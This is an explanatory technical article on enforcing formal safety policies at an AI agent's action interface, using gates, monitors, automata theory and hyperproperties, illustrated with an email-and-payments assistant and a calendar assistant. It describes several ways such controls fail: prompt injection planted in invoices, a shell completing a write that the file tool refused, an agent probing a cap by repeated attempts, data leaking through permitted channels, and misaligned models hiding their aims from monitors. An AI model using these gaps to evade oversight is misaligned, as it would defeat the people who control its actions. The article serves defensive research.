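# Formal safety specifications on an AI agent's actions instead of its neural network

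## What it means to specify safety at the action interface

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions that other software carries out, such as sending email, editing files, running code or moving money. A formal safety specification on an agent's actions is a mathematically exact rule about which actions may take effect, together with software that enforces the rule. Engineers who take this approach constrain the action interface, the boundary where the model's output becomes an effect on files, networks, money, machines or people, and do not analyse the neural network.

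An older line of research tries to prove properties of the network itself. Work on interface specifications aims to prove a different kind of theorem, and that difference determines much of what such a specification can and cannot guarantee.

### What verifiers prove about a neural network

A neural network computes a function *N* from one list of numbers to another. Most work on verifying networks proves a single form of statement about *N*, which *SpecRepair* (2021) gives compactly. A property is a pair of sets (*X*, *Y*), and the network satisfies it if

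for every input *x* in *X*, the output *N*(*x*) lies in *Y*.

The standard example is an image classifier that labels a photograph of a cat. *X* contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small number ε, and *Y* contains every output in which "cat" has the highest score. A proof then guarantees that no change within that limit makes the network mislabel this photograph. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest between verification tools, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. One benchmark sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, and applies it to two vision transformers, which are similar to the networks inside language models. Transformers are hard to verify, so the benchmark's designers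 limited these to two and three layers. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is still far smaller than the language models that drive current agents.

Specifying what to prove is a bigger obstacle than size. Suppose someone wants to prove that an agent does not leak a certain file, and has to define *X* and *Y*. The set *X* should contain every web page, document and message that might reach the agent. For images, closeness in pixel values gives a workable region, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that such distances make little sense for natural language or source code, and counts finding suitable properties among the hardest problems in the field. Another option is to define the region over embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) explains that a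 verifier might then prove that a chatbot recognises every sentence in a region as the question "are you human?", even though the region also contains a sentence with a different meaning, so the proof guarantees a wrong answer for that sentence. It is also not possible to simply list the sentences in a region, because the embedding function has no inverse.

The set *Y* is even harder to define. A language model's output at each step is a list of scores for the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Whether the resulting text leaks the file depends on what the file contains, who receives the text and what earlier messages have revealed. The agent could also translate the file, encode it, or spread it over ten harmless-looking emails, so no set of score lists corresponds to "leaks". The property above also concerns only a single evaluation of the network, while an agent evaluates its network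 many times during one run and receives results from the outside world in between.

### The same question asked of the interface

The alternative quantifies over the model's outputs and leaves its inputs alone:

for every sequence of outputs the model could produce, the trace that the system carries out satisfies the policy.

A trace is the ordered record of the actions an agent has carried out in one run, with their arguments and results. A policy is a formal statement of which traces are acceptable. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that an agent satisfies a policy whichever actions its model chooses. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the model as a procedure with no body. Dafny must therefore allow for the procedure returning any value of its declared type, which here covers every action the interface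 offers. The proof uses induction over steps. It shows that the starting state is acceptable and that, from any acceptable state, the surrounding software responds to any action with a permitted effect or no effect and ends in an acceptable state.

One such proof covers three kinds of model that safety researchers usually treat separately. A mistaken model confuses two recipients with similar names. A manipulated model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. A misaligned model pursues an aim its developers never intended, perhaps while hiding it. The proof covers all three because each model affects the world only through its outputs, and the theorem applies to every possible output, including those a brilliant adversary would pick. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* applies the same reasoning to prompt injection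 alone. Its analyser checks the proposed action against hard rules instead of trying to detect the planted text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes this approach as making the medium safe and leaving the model as it is.

The guarantee holds only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A policy can cover copying out model weights, making irreversible payments, destroying files and tampering with monitoring software, because these all require the agent to act through the interface. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception, which concern what a message means, outside the method's scope, so an email that the policy permits can still contain a lie.

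The range of actions an interface allows matters just as much. If it includes "run any program", a single action can do anything a program can do. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude from this case that no algorithm can determine in general whether an agent is safe. They define a dangerous program as any program that computes the same function as some known dangerous one, and construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe amounts to predicting whether the harmless program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. For the same reason, no filter can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. With finite memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable.

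The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that a gate can understand the code it admits. It is a weaker objection to policies on effects. Software that guards network connections can compare the address with a list when a program tries to open a connection, without determining what function the program computes. Interface-level guarantees avoid the theorem's limit because they don't depend on predicting what a program will do, but this restricts them to rules that can be checked at the moment of the effect.

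### One turn, from text to effect

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles a person's email and payments through tools such as send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount). Suppose the user asks it to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this morning.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a context from standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and the text of the invoice. The model then generates text token by token, including a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is transfer, and the arguments are the plumber's account and the amount 240. The harness parses the call, finds the function and passes it the arguments. Nothing changes outside the computer's memory until the function's code connects to the bank and submits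 the payment. The harness then adds the bank's reply to the context, and the next turn begins. That reply may be false. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) distinguishes the true result of a call from the value the agent observes, because an attacker may control what a tool returns. The invoice could also contain a line telling the model to forward the user's contacts.

Engineers can constrain this path at four places. During generation, the decoding software can enforce a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed, by removing every token that would break the rules. Types apply when the harness parses the call. If transfer takes a positive number and an account identifier, the harness rejects anything else. Types can also constrain whole programs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the agent writes programs in Scala 3, and the compiler rejects code that forges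 access rights or leaks information from computations that are supposed to have no side effects. An allowlist of permitted tools, recipients or file locations applies after parsing and before the function runs. While the function runs, the execution environment limits which files it can open and which machines it can contact. For example, *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It refers requests outside its preset profile to another language model, so a proof about the interception would not cover that model's decisions.

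| Constraint | Where it acts | What it stops in the assistant | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | While the model generates text | A malformed transfer request | A well-formed transfer to a thief |
| Typed call | When the harness parses the call | A negative amount, or text in place of an account | A valid amount to the wrong account |
| Allowlist | Before the function runs | A transfer to an unlisted account | Private data sent to a listed recipient |
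| Execution environment | While the function's code runs | A connection to any machine but the bank and the mail server | A harmful email through the mail server |

Constraints near the model work with meaningful units, such as a payment of 240 to the plumber, but they cover only what the agent declares. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls for this reason, and puts its own monitor at the layer where data enters and leaves the isolated system. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) documents the gap in three command-line agents whose path checks covered one tool but not another, so the shell could complete a file write that the file tool had refused. Constraints in the execution environment cover such writes whichever tool makes them, but at that level a payment is only a stream of bytes to a permitted address. As *AgentTrust* (2026) observes, an agent that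 sends a customer database out through a permitted web connection is operating entirely within its sandbox. Getting both meaningful units and coverage beyond declared actions requires constraints at more than one level.

### Three policies for the assistant

Ray gives the email and payments assistant three policies:

- Private data: never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
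- Daily cap: never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.
- Revocation: once the user has revoked access, send nothing further.

In this example, the cap is 500 and the assistant has sent Ana 300 in the morning and 150 at noon, so the trace contains two transfers. The model now proposes a third, of 100. A gate is software that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total of each day's transfers to each recipient and allows a new transfer only if the total would stay at or below 500. Here the total would reach 550, so the gate blocks the transfer, and the trace still contains two. The gate must take the date from a clock that the agent cannot set. The revocation policy needs only one bit of memory, which flips when the user withdraws permission.

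Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the executed trace never violates the policy, whatever stream of proposals arrives, and transparent if it leaves a stream of compliant proposals unchanged. A gate that blocks everything is sound, so soundness alone is a poor measure of a system that people want to use. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without any policy violation, as the primary measure of enforcement.

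All three of the assistant's policies are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that every violation occurs at some finite point in a single trace and nothing afterwards can undo it. The transfer that takes Ana's total to 550 is one such point. A requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation is a liveness property, which demands that something happen at some time. No finite trace is enough to violate it, because the confirmation may still come. A gate has no good time to intervene, because it cannot retract a payment already sent, and blocking the payment in advance also blocks the runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray proves that gates which act before irreversible actions and don't alter compliant runs can enforce only safety properties. Some requirements, such as that the assistant's emails not depend on a secret salary figure, are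 hyperproperties, which one can check only by comparing runs.

The private-data policy is much harder to enforce than the cap, though it looks as simple. "Contains personal information" is a semantic predicate, a condition on what content means, and no available program can decide it exactly. Information-flow labels avoid this problem by tracking where data came from instead of what it means. A label marks how secret or how trustworthy data is, and it follows the data as software copies and combines it. If the user's payroll file is labelled "private" and a stranger's email is labelled "untrusted", a summary that draws on both carries both labels. The gate can then refuse to send anything labelled private to an unapproved address without interpreting the content. The weak point is the model, because labels survive only if every step that transforms the data passes them on, and *PACE* (2026)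 notes that tool-using agents send data across boundaries too opaque for that. A cautious gate must assume that anything the model writes after reading the payroll file may contain part of it, so it will block some harmless emails.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the daily cap, this includes the gate, the clock, the stored totals, the code that makes payments and the operating system beneath them. The main attraction of the approach is that the language model is not included, but what must be trusted can still be substantial. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, yet the application must still supply correct descriptions of the tools and their effects, classifications of data sources, and lookup rules. If a compromised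 company directory returns the wrong address, the email goes to the wrong person even though the gate applied its rule correctly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also requires that the model reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and that untrusted text enter the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read. An agent that runs an unmonitored browser breaks these assumptions, as does one whose retrieval system carries memory from one session to the next.

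### Origins in computer security and control engineering

The gate comes from a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that some user would be malicious and able to run arbitrary programs, much as an engineer might assume the worst about a language model. His panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough that its analysis and testing are assuredly complete. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended this check while working on the user's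 behalf. If one counted the operating system as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. The refused file write that succeeds through the shell in *Ring-0 by Default* also violates the requirement that the check always apply.

Control engineers developed a similar design because they worried that their best controllers were too complex to verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes this design, the Simplex architecture, as using simplicity to control complexity. An unverified controller runs the system as long as each of its commands keeps the system in a state from which a simple, trusted controller can still hold it stable. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within limits that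 older control laws, developed for the 747, can handle. Mehmood (2021) notes that the trusted computing base in the original design consists of the simple controller and the module that switches between the two controllers. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapted the design to neural controllers. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their gate, called a shield, either offers the learner only safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, during which up to six litres may flow in. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It can prevent overflows because its designers supplied a rough but reliable model of how the tank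 behaves and computed in advance every state from which an overflow could become unavoidable. Designers of an email assistant have no comparable model of the people who will read its messages. Ray points to two further differences, which are that the assistant's actions carry unbounded data and that a fallible judge has to decide whether some of the conditions in its policies are met.

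## Theorems on the policies a gate can enforce

A shield can predict the effects of an action because its designers gave it a model of the water tank. A gate on an email assistant has only a record of what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes next. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which policies software can enforce with that information. Those policies depend on whether the software may halt the agent, delay its actions, or only refuse them one at a time.

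### Monitors that can only halt a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and end the run if the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class. Such a monitor has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that any policy it enforces must meet:

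- A single run is enough to judge compliance, because the monitor sees only the run in progress.
- A violation is permanent. If the monitor let an unacceptable partial run continue in the hope of a later repair, the run might end before the repair came.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to halt the program at some definite point.

Together these conditions define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a run enforces safety properties and nothing else.

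Schneider expressed such policies as security automata, which are state machines that check each step before the program takes it. One of them forbids sending messages after reading a file. It starts in a state that permits everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the run. Another automaton can block a seller who has received a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. If the seller takes the money and stops, the seller has not violated any policy the automaton can express, because delivery might still come.

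Safety properties also combine easily, because monitors in series enforce all their policies at once. Engineers can therefore write the assistant's daily cap and its revocation rule separately. A monitor may also enforce a stricter policy than its designers want, because removing further runs never breaks a safety property. However, the stricter monitor stops some acceptable runs, and in the extreme case it permits no runs at all.

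### Monitors that hold actions back

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, modelled them as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can hold a suspicious action in a buffer, let the program continue as if the action had succeeded, and carry it out once the sequence of actions proves acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly, recording intended changes and applying them only when the transaction is complete.

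An edit automaton can enforce the liveness property that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It buffers each payment until the program issues a confirmation, then releases the waiting payments and the confirmation in their original order. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payments.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for every infinite renewal property, provided that doing nothing complies and a program can decide whether a finite run complies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. On a compliant run, the automaton can therefore keep emptying its buffer without releasing anything unacceptable. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

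The payment policy qualifies only because one confirmation covers all the payments before it. If each payment needed its own confirmation, the agent could pay Ana, pay Ben, confirm Ana's payment, pay Carl, confirm Ben's, and so on forever. Every payment would eventually be confirmed, but after the first payment at least one would always be waiting. The record so far would never be acceptable, so the automaton would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for a program that opens and closes several resources, and conclude that edit automata can enforce such a rule only when there is a single resource.

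### Gates that must decide at once

Ray extends this theory to agents whose actions carry data, such as a recipient and an amount. Ray's gate receives the history of effects, the proposed action, and exact answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient is on the approved list. A blocked action counts as an empty action, and Ray judges a run by the effects left after deleting the empty actions.

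As before, a sound gate never lets the executed trace violate the policy, and a transparent gate leaves compliant proposals unchanged. The theorem requires a strict form of transparency, in which the executed trace of a compliant stream matches the proposed one after every step.

Ray proves in Theorem 1 that, for any policy that permits at least one trace, a gate can be sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton can recognise its good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite trace that can still be extended into a compliant one. A register automaton is a state machine with a fixed number of memory cells for data such as names. Ray adds counters to it, including a separate one for each recipient if the policy needs it.

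One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the actions that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. Every prefix of the executed trace is then good, which is enough to satisfy a safety property. If the sequence of actions the agent proposes already complies, all its prefixes are good and the gate never intervenes.

Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace *x* violates the policy, although each of its finite prefixes can be extended to a compliant trace. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, some compliant trace matches *x* up to and including the proposed action, and transparency requires the gate to allow that action on the compliant trace. The gate receives the same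 history and proposal on *x*, so it must allow the action there too. It therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that neither randomising the gate's decisions nor letting it substitute actions helps.

The required automaton runs the gate on any finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate does not allow an action. Transparency guarantees that every good prefix passes, and soundness guarantees that every bad one fails.

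Ray's formal definition of soundness is slightly too weak for this proof. Under it, a run is unsafe only if some finite prefix cannot be extended to satisfy the policy, and *x* has no such prefix. A gate that allowed everything would therefore enforce the payment policy, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness also requires an infinite executed trace to satisfy the policy.

The payment policy is the simplest case, because the gate must allow or block each payment while it is still uncertain whether a confirmation will follow. The gate cannot delay a payment in Ray's model because transparency requires the executed and proposed traces to match after every step. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a similar lockstep requirement but leave it out of their definition of enforcement. Ray attributes the difference from edit automata to irreversibility, but software can hold an irreversible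 payment in a queue as easily as any other. An engineer who can tolerate delay could therefore hold each payment until the agent has queued a confirmation.

This stops working when the agent needs the result of the delayed action. If the confirmation must quote the bank's reference number, the agent cannot write it until the payment has been made. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same limit for email. A monitor cannot withhold a message until it has checked whether the program misuses the reply, because the reply comes only after the message is sent. Language-model agents often choose each action after reading the result of the last, so this limit applies to them.

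Some requirements about the future can be replaced with requirements about the past that a gate can enforce. "No payment until the user has received a notice of it" is a safety property, and a gate can check it before the money leaves. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. The monitor checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, but it checks obligations that await a later step only when the run ends. By then it can report a missing confirmation but cannot prevent the payment. Developers can also check a complete plan for required later steps before the agent starts.

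### The daily cap and the revocation rule, step by step

Suppose the daily cap is 100 and the assistant proposes transfers of 60, 30, 20 and 10 to Ana on the same day. For the revocation rule, suppose the user withdraws access between two emails. The table shows how both automata run on these examples.

| Policy | Event | State before | Gate's decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Transfer 60 to Ana | 0 | Allow: 0 + 60 = 60 | 60 |
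| Cap | Transfer 30 to Ana | 60 | Allow: 60 + 30 = 90 | 90 |
| Cap | Transfer 20 to Ana | 90 | Block: 90 + 20 = 110 | 90 |
| Cap | Transfer 10 to Ana | 90 | Allow: 90 + 10 = 100 | 100 |
| Revocation | Email to Ana | Access granted | Allow | Access granted |
| Revocation | User withdraws access | Access granted | None: the gate only records it | Access revoked |
| Revocation | Email to Ben | Access revoked | Block | Access revoked |

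The blocked transfer of 20 leaves the counter at 90, because the counter adds up effects, not attempts. Ray's gate then has to allow the transfer of 10, because it decides from past effects alone and the stream 60, 30, 10 is compliant. Schneider's monitor would have ended the run at the transfer of 20.

A gate of this kind does not record the attempts it blocks. Its automaton is in the same state whether an agent has proposed fifty forbidden transfers or none, so an agent can find the exact limit by trial and error without penalty. Repeated attempts may be the best available evidence that someone has manipulated the agent or that it is pursuing its own aims, and operators who want that evidence have to log the attempts separately.

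The cap needs no reset at midnight because each counter covers one recipient on one day. Ana's first transfer tomorrow starts a new counter at zero.

The revocation rule has the same form as Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file, except that an action by the user triggers the ban. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of its examples forbids any login for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the policy by refusing the login. Similarly, the gate can enforce the revocation rule without controlling when the user revokes access, as long as it controls the emails that follow.

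### Checking the rules themselves

A gate can perfectly enforce a badly written rule. One simple mistake is to write a rule that can never block anything, such as a ban on emails after a flag is set, in a system where no action sets that flag. An operator would like a tool that detects such rules before deployment.

Ray proves that no tool can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. The proof encodes a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. One type of instruction adds one to a counter and moves to another instruction. A second type checks whether a counter is zero, subtracts one if it is not, and chooses the next instruction based on the result. A third type halts the machine. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

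Ray turns the machine into a policy by storing the current instruction and the two counters in the automaton's state. Each time the agent takes the action "tick", the automaton carries out one instruction, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. A second action, "safe", leads to a state that permits everything, so the policy always allows some traces. The policy can then block something exactly when the machine halts, so a tool that detected policies that never block anything would solve the halting problem.

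Enforcing this policy is nevertheless easy, because the gate carries out only one instruction per action in the current run, whereas the undecidable question concerns all possible runs. An operator could therefore have a gate that works correctly but no general way to find out whether it will ever block anything.

Most everyday limits avoid the problem because their counters only go up. Ray defines a fragment of the rule language in which counters never decrease and each test compares one counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. Rules for one recipient cannot read another recipient's counter, and separate parts of the rule set cannot read each other's state. The fragment covers spending caps, quotas, rate limits, revocation, and requiring a user to authenticate before gaining access. Deciding whether a rule set in this fragment can ever block anything is in PSPACE,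 the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may still grow exponentially.

Two simplifications make the check possible. First, the total never decreases, so once it exceeds a cap of 100, the checker doesn't have to track by how much. The counter therefore needs only 102 values, one for each total from 0 to 100 and one for everything above. Second, recipients don't affect each other, so if any run can push a recipient over the cap, a run with only one recipient can too. The checker therefore has to consider only one recipient, however many there are. Ray supplements the written proof with a program that compares the simplified and full versions for caps up to three and traces up to five actions long.

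The restrictions are easy to break by accident. For example, a refund that lowers a running total makes a counter go down. Even counters that only go up can cause a problem if a rule compares two of them, because the difference between them can fall. Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary when they studied whether a given policy is enforceable at all. The question is decidable but PSPACE-complete when a finite-state machine can recognise the policy. It is undecidable for policies that need a context-free grammar, which can describe structures such as nested brackets.

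None of these checks can show whether a rule expresses what the operator wanted. For example, if an operator sets a cap of 1,000 but meant 100, the rule passes every check.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 holds relative to the answers the gate receives. For semantic predicates, those answers come from a fallible judge, and Ray proves separate statistical results for that case. Even the cap depends on how the gate identifies recipients. If Ana has two accounts and the gate treats them as two recipients, she can receive 200 in a day without the agent violating the formal policy.

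The theorems also assume that every relevant action passes through the gate. Schneider points out that the effectiveness of a rule against sending messages depends on how it defines "send". A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. Li and colleagues assume that their monitor has a complete record of tool calls, and note that this record doesn't cover computation inside an opaque script. If the record omits a forbidden action, the monitor misses a violation. If it omits a validation step that took place, the monitor blocks an acceptable call.

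A cap enforced with a counter can fail even when every action passes through a gate. If two copies of an assistant each have their own gate and their own total for Ana, each can send her 60, and she receives 120 despite a cap of 100. The same can happen with a single gate if it checks two simultaneous transfers against the old total before recording either. The theorem describes one gate that handles one action at a time, and an implementation has to behave the same way.

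In the model, a blocked action becomes an empty one, which amounts to assuming that blocking is harmless. Ray states that this leaves out delays, retries, changes to the agent's memory, and whether the agent can see that the gate has refused it. Soundness still holds despite these omissions, because it covers every stream of proposals, including those from an agent that reacts to being blocked. However the agent responds, the recorded total for Ana never passes 100. But the theorem doesn't cover harms that the policy leaves out, and a blocked agent may turn to one of them. In one experiment, Ray ran an agent on 389 pairs of tasks with and without a gate that relied on a fallible judge. The gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray takes such cases as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next.

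Doing nothing can also cause the damage directly. If rent of 150 is due on Friday and the cap is 100, the gate will correctly block the payment and the user will miss the deadline. Limits on the number of steps have a related flaw. Suppose a policy requires a confirmation within the three actions after each payment. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by allowing two other actions and then blocking everything except a confirmation. If the agent never proposes one, it stays blocked forever and the payment stays unconfirmed, even though the trace contains no violation.

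If the limit is in units of time, a monitor cannot guarantee even formal compliance. Basin and colleagues consider the policy that every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. It is a safety property, because a late delivery cannot be undone. If three ticks of the clock follow a request without a delivery, the run still complies. The fourth tick violates the policy, and no monitor can prevent a tick. Schneider had already used a similar rule, that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. Basin and colleagues therefore use a stricter notion of safety, under which the monitor must be able to prevent the step that makes a violation irreparable.

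A deadline thus breaks two of the assumptions, because blocking is no longer harmless and the event that completes the violation never passes through the gate. Exact answers don't help, because even a gate with the exact date the rent is due may have no action to refuse. The gate also has nothing to block when an agent discovers a fault and deliberately fails to report it, although a policy on actions can stop that agent from deleting the evidence.

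Such duties require software that acts without waiting for a proposal. An edit automaton can insert actions, although Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack the secret keys an action requires. The Simplex architecture keeps a complete trusted controller ready to take over. A scheduled bank transfer that the agent cannot cancel would be enough for the rent, but no comparably simple substitute is available for duties that call for judgement, such as deciding which faults to report.

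## Theorems on policies that need comparison or judgement

A gate can enforce the daily cap because a single run contains everything needed to detect a violation, and because a program can check a sum of money exactly. Many other policies lack one of these features. Some prohibit an assistant's behaviour from depending on a secret, and detecting such a dependence requires comparing runs. Others concern what a message means, which no available program can determine exactly.

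### Policies on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of policies that require comparison. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible traces together. One example is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. A run with a ten-second delay is acceptable if enough other runs are fast, so nobody can judge that run alone.

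The best-known hyperproperty in computer security is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for computers whose users hold different clearances. It requires that the commands of highly cleared users have no effect on what other users observe. A trace is therefore acceptable only if the system can also produce a second trace with the same public events but without the secret commands. For an email assistant, the secret input might be a salary file, and the public events might be the emails it sends.

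Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties, because a finite number of finite traces is enough to prove a violation and nothing that happens later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy *k*-safety if *k* traces are always enough. An ordinary safety property is 1-safety, and a rule that two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs is 2-safety. Suppose a system splits a secret into five shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and each run may output one share. The rule that the system must never output all five is 5-safety, because it can take five runs to break it.

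Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies a *k*-safety policy exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. Anyone who can run an agent twice and compare the results can therefore treat a 2-safety policy like any other safety property, but a gate on a deployed agent normally has only one run to check.

Restricting a system can make it violate a hyperproperty it previously satisfied, which cannot happen with a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone restricts the system to the runs that output the secret bit, it leaks the bit every time. Adding restrictions to an agent can therefore make it violate a secrecy policy. This cannot happen with *k*-safety policies, because any subset of a compliant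 set of runs also complies.

### A meeting slot that depends on a hidden reason

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to agents whose tool calls a guard approves one at a time. In its main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why a slot is busy. In one version of the calendar, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both versions, so each message is allowed. But a colleague who knows how the assistant behaves can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

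The policy that this behaviour violates is a condition on every pair of runs *t* and *t*′:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

The term low(*t*) is the request and any other input that is not sensitive, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. The function *D* extracts the part of that context that the disclosure may depend on, which is whether each slot is free or busy. The disclosure is obs(*t*), and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as which slots the assistant offers. The two runs above have the same request and free and busy slots but different offers, so together they violate the condition.

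Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this condition. For any run, there is a possible system that can produce only that run. The condition then compares the run with itself, so the system complies and an alarm would be false. The monitor can therefore never raise an alarm, however intelligent it is and however much of the run it records.

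The result applies only if the authorised information leaves the assistant some choice, as it does for most assistants that are useful. If the assistant always had to offer the earliest free slot, the list of free slots would determine the offer, and the hidden reason could not affect it. Pandey and colleagues prove that the policy requires comparison exactly when two runs can have the same authorised information and still disclose different things.

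An operator who wants to detect these violations has three options. The first is to accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message the assistant writes after it has read the reasons. The second is to audit the agent offline, on many calendars that differ only in those reasons. The third is to compare runs while the agent is in use. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six guardrails, without running the code, and found that none compares runs. The six include CaMeL and Fides, which track where data comes from.

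A system can also prevent the violation instead of detecting it. If the component that chooses the slot receives only the free and busy times, its choice cannot depend on anything else in the calendar. This requires an extra execution, and the assistant can no longer use the hidden context, for instance to avoid scheduling a team meeting right after a difficult interview.

### Tests on judges and live agents

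Pandey and colleagues gave ten variants of the scheduling example, three times each, to nine language models acting as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judges were given one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one trial of a harmless control. All nine consistently blocked an obvious violation, in which planted text told the agent to forward data to an outsider.

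The same models then saw both runs together. Eight of them flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. This is good evidence that the judges had lacked information rather than ability. The published results don't include a test on harmless pairs, so they don't show how often a judge that compares runs would raise false alarms.

In a separate experiment, Pandey and colleagues tested a failure that a monitor can catch within one run. The task limited the total calendar information an agent could share, and the agent could exceed the limit through a series of disclosures that each looked acceptable. The limit is an ordinary safety property, much like the daily cap. They ran Qwen3-30B on the task 60 times under each of three conditions. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose, it exceeded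 the limit in 20 runs, a difference well within chance. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the limit, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, stayed within the limit even without a guard.

That experiment supports using guards with memory, but it is not evidence that they can detect a dependence on hidden reasons. To test an agent for such a dependence, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 episodes, keeping the free and busy slots fixed and varying only the reason. They found no leaks, which puts the rate below 3.7% per episode with 95% confidence. The audit covered one model on one kind of task, and a model acting to conceal a signal might behave differently.

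Their first analysis of the audit reported a leak because the software counted a word that was phrased differently in the two conditions, although the assistant had offered identical slots in both. Whether two runs "disclose the same thing" depends on the choice of α, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing *D* and α for a realistic task can take considerable human judgement.

### How much one run can reveal

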